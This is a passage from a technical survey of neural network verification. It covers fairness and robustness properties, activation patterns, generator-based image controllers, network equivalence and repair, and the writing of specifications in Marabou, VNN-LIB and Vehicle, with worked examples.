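| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Gender | 0.5 | Violated | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Violated | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Violated | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

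The COMPAS network has three outputs, so some counterexamples could have come from the approximation. Athavale and colleagues ran the original network on one counterexample and measured a confidence of 0.969. The network therefore treats people differently by ethnicity even when its confidence is this high. The proof at 0.999 confidence covers too few decisions to offer much reassurance.

Independence from a protected attribute is a weak form of fairness. Boetius and Leue note that a network that never receives the attribute is automatically independent of it. Such a network can still discriminate, because other inputs, such as a home address, may reveal the attribute.

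### Networks that always give the same answer

A network that ignores its inputs satisfies almost every property in this section, just as it satisfies local robustness. Its output is constant, so it never moves in the wrong direction, changes too much or depends on gender, and no user can influence it by exaggerating. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that relational properties are safety checks for controllers that already perform well in training, and a constant controller would not earn a high reward.

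This reply is reasonable for Pensieve and CMARS, where the counterexamples show that the networks respond to their inputs. It is less convincing for some of the classifiers in the confidence study. Athavale and colleagues report that the networks for two other data sets, Adult and Law School, are globally robust at every confidence above 0.5. Both data sets have only two classes, so the winning label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, and a threshold just above that excludes almost no inputs. The property is then nearly the same as requiring every pair of nearby inputs to get the same label, which only a constant classifier can satisfy.

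The Adult network's accuracy fits this explanation. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About three-quarters of the people in the data do not, so always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The trained network reached 77%. Athavale and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they mention a related one, in which a network satisfies the property automatically because it is never confident and the condition on confidence never applies.

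Searching for two inputs that receive different labels tests for such cases directly. This query also uses two copies of the network, but here the desired answer is SAT, which means that such a pair exists. For controllers, rules about single decisions can serve the same purpose if they require different responses in different situations. For example, a version of Aurora that always gave the same output could not both raise its sending rate in excellent conditions and lower it under heavy loss.

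## Properties of hidden neurons and of pairs of different networks

Nobody can directly describe the relevant inputs to an image classifier, so a query can use the network's hidden neurons to define the region, or a second network to generate the images. Queries that contain two different networks can also check whether one can replace the other.

### Constraints on hidden neurons

The user can fix a ReLU in a query by setting the same bounds on its input that Marabou uses for a case split. A lower bound of 0 makes the ReLU active and an upper bound of 0 makes it inactive, so the solver never has to split on it.

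A list of such choices is an activation pattern. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a small network that has two inputs and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = max(0, 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂), h₄ = max(0, −0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)

y₁ = h₃ − h₄, y₂ = h₄ − h₃

They show that class 1 wins whenever h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive. The query for a violation is

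x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, y₁ ≤ y₂.

This query is SAT even though the claim is true, because at x₁ = x₂ = −1 every ReLU outputs 0 and the two classes tie. Gopinath and colleagues call a ReLU active only if its output is above 0, whereas a lower bound of 0 also allows an input of exactly 0. Changing the first constraint to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.01 makes h₄ equal 0 and y₁ − y₂ equal x₁ − x₂, so the query becomes UNSAT. The constraint on h₂ is also necessary, because without it the input (4, 3) is a counterexample, with y₁ = −0.2 and y₂ = 0.2.

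### Patterns in an aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. One starts from a single input and records which ReLUs are active. It then removes ReLUs from the pattern, beginning with the last layer, as long as Reluplex can still prove that the remaining pattern guarantees the same output. Linear inequalities on the inputs define the resulting region, so it is easy to describe, but it may be tiny. On a small digit classifier, such patterns matched between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images.

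The other method uses only one hidden layer. A decision tree learns which combinations of active and inactive neurons go with a given output, and a modified version of Reluplex then checks them. These patterns usually match more inputs, because one pattern in a late layer can cover many separate regions of the input space.

For one ACAS Xu network, the tree found a pattern in the fifth hidden layer that was associated with "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs (28%). Reluplex proved only a stricter version, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many inputs match that version. They also proved 3,600 narrower patterns, averaging one minute each.

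Some of the patterns led to rules that nobody had specified. For example, if the intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind and has a relative heading of −2.83 radians, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. Experts on the system confirmed that this rule was valid and new.

Patterns can also replace a long proof with two short ones, one that every input in a region follows a pattern and one that the pattern guarantees the required advisory. With the input ranges of φ10, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. With those of φ6, a direct proof had timed out after 12 hours. No single pattern covered that region, so Gopinath and colleagues divided it and checked the parts in parallel. The longest job took 2 hours and 10 minutes, though some of this gain comes from the parallel computation.

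### Patterns shared by images of one digit

Geng and colleagues build a pattern for each digit from the training images. A ReLU enters the pattern if at least a share δ of the digit's images activate it, or if at least a share δ leave it inactive. The choice of δ determines how many new images the pattern covers. For the digit 1, the results on the test images were:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
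|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

A lower δ tolerates more exceptions per neuron, so more neurons enter the pattern and fewer images follow all of it.

The proof for the digit 1 described earlier uses δ = 0.99 and covers the whole input space, whereas a box of ±0.2 per pixel around one image of a 1 contains counterexamples for three other digits. The often-quoted coverage of 84% applies only to the digit 1. Over all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the pattern of their own digit, but Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the 1.

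They also checked whether one input could follow the patterns of two digits. With δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that none exists for any pair. Many of these proofs need no solver, because no input can follow both patterns if a neuron must be active in one and inactive in the other.

Patterns can also enlarge the box around an example in which robustness can be proved. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples within 0.05 and considered only altered images that follow the digit's pattern for δ = 0.99. All seven were then robust within 0.05, and six within 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they proved robustness for three of seven images within 0.12, ten times the original distance. They point out that the larger box has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, since an image consists of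 3,072 numbers.

That figure overstates the gain. The proof covers only the inputs in the box that follow the pattern, and Geng and colleagues did not measure how much of the box these inputs make up. The CIFAR-10 queries also ruled out only one wrong label per image instead of all nine.

Geng and colleagues describe the pattern for 1 as a possible machine-checkable definition of the digit. But the proof concerns only the network's label, so an image that follows the pattern may not look like a 1. The proof also reveals little about any single image, because checking whether the image follows the pattern requires running the network, which already gives the label.

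### A generator in place of the camera

With a generator network, a user can describe images in terms that people understand. The generator takes the state of the system, such as an aircraft's position, and a few latent variables for everything else that may vary in the image, and it outputs the image. If the user connects this output to the network under test, the combined network has only a few inputs, and the user can state a region for them directly.

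*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The controller's network takes an image from a wing camera, reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

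The researchers collected 10,000 images in a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They trained the generator against a second network that classified images as generated or simulated. This generator had convolutional layers, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. Its four inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which capture differences such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

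The verification had four steps:

1. Divide the range of p (−11 to 11 metres) and the range of θ (−30 to 30 degrees) into 128 parts each, which gives 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all permitted latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Find the cells from which no sequence of moves leads off the runway.

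The solver in the second step combined a modified version of DeepZ, a bound-propagation method, with repeated splitting of the input region. The study did not use Marabou.

The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position across its width if the heading error is fairly small. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, as it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small area around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. This guarantee has no time limit, because the set of reachable cells stops changing.

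*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two simplifications that made the proof feasible: reducing the 200 × 360 colour images to small grey ones and replacing the convolutional generator. The controller already worked with small grey images, so the first simplification was not specific to the proof. Later work has used more realistic generators. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study that included a colour generator with attention layers and checked every image that generator could produce in each cell of a 100 × 100 grid.

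### Learned changes to a photograph

A generator can also alter a real photograph, as in the earlier query that checks whether a change in the weather affects a classifier's answer. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained generators on pairs of original and altered images. The photograph stays fixed in the query, and latent variables of total size at most δ control the change.

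These generators end in a layer of sigmoids, one for each pixel value, so a CIFAR-10 query contains 3,072 of them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues used Marabou with the refinement method for smooth functions described earlier, adding bounds for up to 30 sigmoids in the first round and up to twice as many in each further round. For one pair of networks, refinement raised the largest δ they could prove for fog from an average of 0.273 to 0.287, and the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

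The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they proved robust.

| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Blur | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Rotation | MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Scale | MNIST | 95 | 84 | 3 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ has no physical unit, and the same value can mean a strong change for one image or generator and a weak one for another. Fog is the only weather in these tests, and a program added it to the training images, so the generator learned to imitate artificial fog. The term "real-world" in the paper's title therefore somewhat overstates how realistic the tests are.

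Some changes do not need a generator. Wu and colleagues mention in their description of Marabou 2.0 that linear constraints on the pixels can express changes in brightness and uniform haze. Such constraints are the better choice when available, because the proof then doesn't depend on what a generator has learned.

### Images that the generator cannot produce

The main weakness of both studies is that the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. If low sun or a dirty lens produces an image outside this set, the proof does not apply. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that counterexamples make it less serious, since the user can look at the image and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. However, an UNSAT answer comes with no image to inspect, so it is easy to overlook images the generator cannot produce.

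Katz, Corso and colleagues measured part of the gap. For each training image, they used a verification tool to find the closest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 equals turning one pixel from white to black. The measure correctly ranked the generator they used above another that left out large parts of the centre line. But it compares the generator only with its own training images, so it cannot detect that other runways, weather or times of day are missing.

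They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced images with visible faults near the limits. They report that this barely affected the measure, but the proof holds only for the narrower range.

Even a good generator rarely reproduces a real image exactly, so a user could let every pixel differ from the generator's output by up to a margin r. If r is at least as large as the greatest measured distance, the proof covers all the training images. These constraints are linear, but they add 128 free variables to the taxiing queries and may include images that the controller handles badly. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work.

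### Replacing a network with a smaller one

Developers often shrink a network before they install it on a device. Pruning removes neurons that contribute little, and quantisation replaces precise numbers with integers. To check that the smaller network g still behaves like the original f, the user gives both the same input x in one query and searches for a difference of at least ε:

f(x) − g(x) ≥ ε or g(x) − f(x) ≥ ε.

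This resembles comparing two runs of one network, except that the inputs are equal and the weights differ. If neither condition has a solution for any output, the networks are equivalent within the margin ε.

Whether two networks are equivalent depends on the input region. Removing the second neuron from a network that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) leaves max(0, x). The two functions are identical for inputs from 0 to 1, but between −1 and 1 they differ by as much as 1. Two classifiers whose scores differ by at most ε can still assign different labels. This bound guarantees the same label only where one network's highest score exceeds its other scores by more than 2ε.

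According to Wu and colleagues, researchers have used Marabou inside pruning algorithms that keep the output within a chosen margin. Marabou can also verify quantised networks directly, through its constraints for rounding and clipping, so the proof applies to the network that will run. Common software doesn't save such networks in the usual ONNX format, so the user has to enter the rounding and clipping operations by hand.

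Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, discusses the worst-case complexity of such questions. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete, so searching for a difference is as hard as an ordinary ReLU query. Allowing a margin does not make this easier in general. The hardness proof compares a constant 0 with a network that either always outputs 0 or reaches 1 somewhere, so it also works for any margin below 1. Finding the smallest equivalent network is a harder kind of problem, because it requires deciding whether some smaller network agrees with the original on every input. Pruning algorithms avoid this by checking particular candidates, so they can guarantee that the result is accurate without showing that it is the smallest possible.

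### The smallest change that corrects an error

A developer may want to correct a network's wrong answer for a known input while changing the weights as little as possible. Wu and colleagues report that researchers have used Marabou to find such changes that are provably minimal.

Some queries fix the input and treat the weights as unknown. If only one layer's weights may change, the values entering that layer are constants, so its weighted sums are linear in the unknown weights and Marabou can handle them exactly. If two successive layers may change, unknown weights in the second multiply values that depend on unknown weights in the first, and linear constraints cannot express these products.

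For example, the two-neuron network outputs 0.5 when x = 0.5. Suppose the output there should be at least 0.8, and only the output weights, which are both 1, may change. If each weight may change by at most 0.5, the highest possible output is 0.75, so the query is UNSAT. With a limit of 0.7, the query is SAT, which is the desired answer here. Repeating the query with other limits narrows the smallest sufficient change to 0.6. This change also affects other inputs: at x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.6. A minimal correction therefore requires rechecking every property that the network satisfied before.

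Repairing a property over a whole region is much harder, because one set of weights has to work for every input. Wurm gives only upper bounds on the difficulty. If the new weights must come from a finite set, the problem is at most one level above ordinary verification in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. If they can be any real numbers, the known bound is higher. Wurm conjectures that the problem is as hard as these bounds allow.

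Treating weights as unknowns makes verification harder even without repair. Wurm shows that deciding whether small errors in stored weights could produce an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even when the network has no ReLUs and the errors are very small. His proof relies on some stored weights being used in two places, as in convolutional layers. The problem does not arise when verifying a particular quantised network, because its weights are known constants, but it does arise when a single query covers every possible rounding of the weights.

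## How practitioners write specifications

Each query in the studies above began as a requirement in words, such as "do not tell an aircraft to keep its course when another approaches head-on". Someone has to translate the requirement into inequalities over the network's variables, because the solver works only with those. If the translation is wrong, the solver still returns SAT or UNSAT, but for a different requirement.

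### From a requirement to two queries

The example of a car that must stay on a road in a crosswind is small enough to follow from start to finish. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) adapted it in *Vehicle* from a control problem published in 1990 to demonstrate their specification language, also called Vehicle. In a second *Vehicle* paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) added the conversion from metres to the numbers the network uses.

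The road is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, and its output c is the change in the car's sideways velocity. The network must satisfy

−1.25 < c + 2s − r < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

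The limit of 1.25 follows from the car's motion. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would repeat its last sideways move. If q is its current position and q₋ its previous one, its next position is therefore

q + (q − q₋) + c + d = 2q − q₋ + c + d,

where d is the change in wind speed. The readings are s = q + e and r = q₋ + e₋, where e and e₋ are the sensor errors. Substituting them gives

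next position = (c + 2s − r) − 2e + e₋ + d.

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1. This leaves 1.25 of the 3 metres for the network.

Turning this requirement into queries takes five steps:

1. Choose the input region. A car on the road is within 3 metres of the centre, and the sensor may add 0.25 metres, so both readings range from −3.25 to 3.25.
2. Convert the units. The 2025 network expects each reading on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for −4 metres and 1 for 4 metres. The inputs are therefore X₀ = (s + 4)/8 and X₁ = (r + 4)/8, and both limits become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output Y equals c and needs no conversion.
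3. State the desired output in the same numbers. Since s = 8X₀ − 4 and r = 8X₁ − 4, the requirement becomes 2.75 < Y + 16X₀ − 8X₁ < 5.25.
4. Negate it. A violation has Y + 16X₀ − 8X₁ ≤ 2.75 or Y + 16X₀ − 8X₁ ≥ 5.25.
5. Split the "or". Each half goes into its own query with the same input limits, and the requirement holds if both queries are UNSAT.

### Mistakes that the solver cannot detect

Suppose the user forgets the second step and gives the limits in metres to a network that takes inputs from 0 to 1. The ideal controller is c = r − 2s, which becomes Y = 4 − 16X₀ + 8X₁ in the network's units. The mistaken query limits the inputs to between −3.25 and 3.25 and requires Y + 2X₀ − X₁ ≥ 1.25. It is SAT at X₀ = X₁ = 0, where Y = 4. An input of 0 stands for −4 metres, which is already off the road, and the network is correct. A user who reads the 0 as metres will see a car in the middle of the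 road that suddenly swerves.

The same mistake can also let a dangerous network pass verification. If Y = X₁ − 2X₀, both mistaken queries are UNSAT because Y + 2X₀ − X₁ is always 0. But when the current reading is 3 metres and the previous one was 0, this network outputs only −1.25. The car's next position is then 4.75 metres from the centre, even with a perfect sensor and steady wind.

A specification can also list the inputs in a different order from the program. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes a braking controller whose program passes speed first and distance second, while the printed requirement lists distance first. Both are plain numbers, so a solver would accept either order.

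Confusing the lowest score with the highest in the ACAS Xu aircraft networks can be just as misleading. If the user reversed the four output inequalities of φ3, the solver would check whether "clear of conflict" can rank last. It could then return UNSAT even for a network that always advises "clear of conflict".

Another common problem is an input region that includes impossible states. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input, encoded as 1 or 0. Users often write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97. The exact condition, x = 0 or x = 1, adds a case split for each such input, which makes a network with many of them much slower to verify.

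Language classifiers have the same problem on a larger scale. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark's developers generate variants of a sentence with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains all their points. The solver checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be irrelevant. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

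If the extra states only make the region larger, an UNSAT answer is still valid for the real ones. Removing them can be less safe than it looks, because the proof works step by step and the next reading must always fall inside the region again. With the ideal controller, the car would stay within 1.75 metres of the centre and its readings would never exceed 2 metres, so a user might want to ignore a counterexample at 3.2 metres and shrink the region. However, if the region extends to R metres, the network's share of the error must stay below R − 2, so cutting R from 3.25 to 3 lowers the limit on the output from 1.25 to 1.

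Two simple checks catch many of these mistakes. The user can run the network on an input whose correct answer is known and check that the output inequalities hold or fail as they should. The user can also delete the output inequalities and run the query again, which should now return SAT. If it returns UNSAT, no input satisfies the remaining constraints, so the original UNSAT answer showed nothing about the network's outputs.

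### Four ways to write the query

Marabou's own property file lists inequalities, with x for inputs and y for outputs. For the first of the car's two queries it would contain:

```
x0 >= 0.09375
x0 <= 0.90625
x1 >= 0.09375
x1 <= 0.90625
+y0 +16x0 -8x1 <= 2.75
```

All lines in a file must hold at the same time, so the other query needs a second file. The format is short and easy to read, but it doesn't record where the numbers came from.

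With the Python interface, the program can calculate them:

```python
from maraboupy import Marabou

net = Marabou.read_onnx("steering.onnx")
now, before = net.inputVars[0].flatten()
change = net.outputVars[0].flatten()[0]

for reading in (now, before):
    net.setLowerBound(reading, (-3.25 + 4) / 8)
    net.setUpperBound(reading, ( 3.25 + 4) / 8)

# change + 16*now - 8*before <= 2.75
net.addInequality([change, now, before], [1, 16, -8], 2.75)
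net.solve()
```

Wu and colleagues also describe a newer style in which the user writes constraints almost as ordinary formulas, such as `Var(X[0]) >= 0.1`. The Python interface is the most flexible of Marabou's own options because a program can add variables, transition constraints and more copies of the network. Marabou's developers also teach it to new users, as in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, July 2026).

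Property files and Python programs for Marabou do not work with other solvers. VNN-LIB 1.0, which Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) present in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, is a common format that many solvers can read. It allows "or", so one file covers both violations:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
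(assert (>= X_0 0.09375))
(assert (<= X_0 0.90625))
(assert (>= X_1 0.09375))
(assert (<= X_1 0.90625))
(assert (or
  (<= (+ Y_0 (* 16.0 X_0) (* -8.0 X_1)) 2.75)
  (>= (+ Y_0 (* 16.0 X_0) (* -8.0 X_1)) 5.25)))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= a b)` means a ≤ b. Files in this format get very long for larger networks. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a local robustness specification for 792 inputs and ten labels that fills about 2,000 lines, although its mathematical definition fits on one line.

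Some solvers may also reject the last assertion because it combines inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the features version 1.0 lacks, but the developers of version 2.0 report that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. These accounts probably differ because version 1.0 has no official grammar, which leaves each solver's developers to decide which formulas its parser accepts.

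The LinearizeNN benchmark avoids constraints that mix inputs and outputs by changing the network. Its requirement has the same form as the car's: the output of an aircraft taxiing controller must stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so the property refers only to outputs. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou in 2022 because solvers based on bound propagation could not handle mixed constraints. With the modified networks, nine tools solved all 60 instances in the 2026 competition, so mixed constraints are no longer a strong reason to prefer Marabou.

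In Vehicle, the user states the requirement itself, in metres and without negating it:

```
type Readings = Tensor Rat [2]

now = 0
before = 1

@network
steer : Readings -> Tensor Rat [1]

scale : Readings -> Readings
scale m = foreach i . (m ! i + 4) / 8

plausible : Readings -> Bool
plausible m = forall i . -3.25 <= m ! i <= 3.25

@property
staysOnRoad : Bool
staysOnRoad = forall m . plausible m =>
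  -1.25 < steer (scale m) ! 0 + 2 * m ! now - m ! before < 1.25
```

Here `m ! now` selects one entry of a list, and `Rat` stands for rational numbers. The types let the compiler reject a network with the wrong number of inputs, but not one that receives its two inputs in the wrong order. The names `now` and `before` make that mistake easier to notice.

| | Property file | Python interface | VNN-LIB 1.0 | Vehicle |
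|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the specification | The network's | The network's, though the program can calculate them | The network's | The user's |
| Negation | By hand | By hand | By hand | Automatic |
| Alternatives joined by "or" | Separate files | One query or several | One file | Automatic |
| Several network copies | No | Yes | Only by merging them into one network | Yes |
| Solvers | Marabou | Marabou | Many | Marabou |

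### From Vehicle to Agda

Vehicle's compiler carries out the five steps automatically. It negates the property, which turns "for all readings" into a search for one pair of readings. The negated double inequality gives two alternatives, so the compiler creates a query for each. It then replaces the readings in metres with the network's inputs, using s = 8X₀ − 4 and r = 8X₁ − 4. It removes any other variables left in the inequalities by combining each lower limit on a variable with each upper limit on it. For example, a ≤ t and t ≤ b become a ≤ b.

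The result is the pair of Marabou queries derived above. The compiler stores them in a tree that records how their answers combine. Vehicle then runs Marabou on each query and converts any counterexample back into the user's units. A counterexample at X₀ = 0.5 and X₁ = 0.75 would appear as readings of 0 and 2 metres.

Two UNSAT answers prove only the inequality about the network. To prove that the car stays on the road, Daggitt and colleagues modelled its motion in Agda, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Their theorem covers any sequence of wind changes and sensor errors within the limits. The proof is by induction. The car starts in the centre of the road, and if it is on the road at one step, the inequality and the equation for its next position imply that it is still on the road at the next. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, although each Marabou query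 contains only one copy of the network.

In Agda, the network is a function with known properties but no visible contents. Vehicle exports the proved property together with a reference to a file that contains Marabou's results and a digital fingerprint of the network. Each time Agda checks the proof, Vehicle compares the fingerprint with the current network file. The comparison is quick, whereas repeating the verification could take hours. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

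Agda therefore checks the reasoning about the car but relies on Vehicle and Marabou to verify the network. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation from Vehicle to solver queries is correct, but they did not prove this for the export back to Agda. They hope to replace the fingerprint with an unsatisfiability proof that the theorem prover can check itself.

The network in the 2022 study had over 20,000 neurons, about a thousand times as many as in earlier proofs in such theorem provers about systems containing neural networks. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't need so many. The ideal controller is a linear function of two readings, so the result is no evidence that Marabou could handle a network of that size on a harder task. The example is more useful for showing that the parts of the proof fit together.

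The same specification can also guide training. Vehicle translates it into a penalty that grows as the network moves further from satisfying the property. Training on this penalty doesn't guarantee that the property will hold, so the user still has to verify the finished network.

Vehicle accepts only specifications that it can turn into linear queries. It rejects two kinds of formula in particular:

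- Non-linear constraints. A rule that the steering must never push the car further from the centre might say that c · s ≤ 0, which multiplies two variables. The user can often rewrite such a rule as linear cases. Here, c must be at most 0 if s is positive and at least 0 if s is negative.
- Alternating quantifiers. Vehicle rejects "for every current reading there is some previous reading at which the network leaves the velocity unchanged", because this combines "every" and "some".

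A curved boundary in a specification sometimes has to be approximated with straight lines. In the earlier cruise-control example, full braking prevents a collision if the gap p is greater than v²/10. Every state that meets this condition also satisfies p > 2v − 10, the tangent to the curve at v = 10, so a proof for the region above the line also covers the region above the curve. But at v = 8, the line allows p = 6.2 while the curve requires more than 6.4, so a counterexample there would be a false alarm. Adding more tangents shrinks the region where false alarms can occur.

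Some Vehicle specifications are more than 300 lines long, which makes a product of two variables hard to find. The compiler therefore traces a non-linear term or an alternating quantifier through the definitions and reports where it comes from.

### The embedding gap

The car's specification exists in two forms. One uses metres and the other the network's numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the functions that convert between them the embedding, for inputs, and the unembedding, for outputs. A proof about the whole system then consists of three parts:

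1. The network satisfies the queries.
2. Any network that satisfies the queries also meets the requirement in physical units.
3. Any controller that meets that requirement keeps the system safe.

For the car, Marabou proves the first part and Agda the third. The second part links them, and the lack of a practical way to prove it is called the embedding gap. Neural network solvers cannot handle arbitrary conversion programs, or inputs such as switches and categories. In a theorem prover, the user would have to write out the queries by hand, which is impractical for a network with thousands of inputs. Developers often write the requirement separately for training, verification and the proof about the system, and trust that the three versions agree.

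Cordeiro and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a problem for programming-language research to solve. They believe verification needs languages with exact definitions, so that a compiler can produce the different versions from one specification and prove that they agree. They list five needs: precise definitions, a way to bridge the embedding gap, agreement between the verified network and the program that actually runs, checkable proofs, and training towards a specification. Of the tools they compare, Vehicle addresses three of these needs and Marabou two, at least partly. CAISAR, another specification platform, also addresses two. It connects to more solvers than Vehicle but not to a theorem prover such as Agda. α,β-CROWN, the most successful solver in the competition, addresses none of the five.

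Researchers who develop several of these tools make this argument, but the mistakes above support it. A compiler that has the units can convert them automatically, so the user can't forget to do it. The user must still supply the requirement, though, and entering a range of −3 to 3 instead of −4 to 4 in the conversion will produce a correct proof about a different system from the one intended.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

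VNN-LIB 2.0 is a smaller step in the same direction. Daggitt (2025) announced it that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, published its theoretical basis in May 2026 and identified four faults in version 1.0:

- It has no formal grammar, so developers have built solvers that accept incompatible variants.
- It describes only one network with one input and one output list. Users have to merge several networks into one file, so they no longer verify the files that they deploy.
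- It has no number types. A network normally runs with rounded numbers, while many solvers treat it as exact, and the user cannot state which is meant.
- It doesn't define the mathematical meaning of a query. Nobody can therefore prove that a solver or compiler interprets it correctly.

Some competition benchmarks needed elaborate workarounds for the second fault. In one, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and its predictions must obey physical laws such as the balance of power at each node. These laws contain sines and cosines, which version 1.0 cannot express, so the developers built the calculation into the network.

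In version 2.0, the car's query begins with a description of the network, after a line that states the version:

```
(declare-network steering
  (declare-input reading real [2])
  (declare-output change real [1]))
(assert (>= reading[0] 0.09375))
```

The remaining assertions follow as before, with the new names. The user can also declare the same network again to compare two runs:

```
(declare-network second (equal-to steering)
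  (declare-input reading2 real [2])
  (declare-output change2 real [1]))
```

A query could require `reading2[0]` to be at least as large as `reading[0]`, keep the previous readings equal, and search for a case where `change2[0]` exceeds `change[0]` by 0.1. In such a case, the car would be at least as far to one side but steer more strongly towards it. Because `equal-to` marks the networks as copies, the solver can reuse results about one for the other. The `isomorphic-to` keyword marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also name a hidden layer and constrain its values.

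The type `real` lets the solver ignore rounding, while a type such as `float32` requires an answer about the numbers the computer uses. Version 2.0 does not allow formulas that mix types, so a query cannot, for example, directly compare a compressed network's integer outputs with the original's `float32` outputs. Declaring both networks as `real` avoids this restriction but removes the effects of rounding, which are often the reason for comparing the networks.

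Version 2.0 gives compilers such as Vehicle a well-defined target, but it doesn't close the embedding gap. It still describes a search for a satisfying input, so the user has to negate the requirement and convert the units.

According to Roy and colleagues, the teams behind several leading solvers committed to supporting the new version. The 2026 competition is better evidence of support. All 24 benchmarks in its main track came in both versions, and tools could fall back to version 1.0 for anything they didn't recognize. In the extended track, however, four of the six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Each of the six was worth up to 100 points, so any tool that scored more than 200 in that track must have read the new format.

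| Solver | Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 | Evidence from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Yes | 600 points in the extended track |
| Vibecheck | Yes | 574 points |
| PyRAT | Yes | 478 points, and its team reports support for several networks and inputs |
| NNV | At least partly | 271 points |
| CORA | At least partly | 158 points, from two benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0 |
| Agate | Partly | Its team reports a parser without strict inequalities |
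| SobolBox | No | Its team specifies version 1.0 |
| Marabou | Unconfirmed | Its 2024 parser predates version 2.0, and it did not compete in 2026 |

Marabou's constraints can already express several networks and conditions on hidden neurons, so it may mainly need a parser. Daggitt offers free parsers in several languages and help with upgrades. Users can find solvers that support a particular feature with the `vnnfilter` tool in the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*.

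### Where requirements come from

Many requirements come from people who know the system. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the aircraft system formulated its well-known properties. Collins Aerospace contributed another set for networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of these properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range under given conditions, and others to move in the right direction when a measurement changes. Experts can write such rules without studying the network, but may overlook something about the system, as the dispute over φ2 showed.

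Practitioners can take the correct answers from an older system. For example, a database index records where each entry is stored, and a network can learn to predict that position. The competition includes such networks, with properties that give the permitted range of positions for each range of entries. These properties are easy to justify because the data determine them completely.

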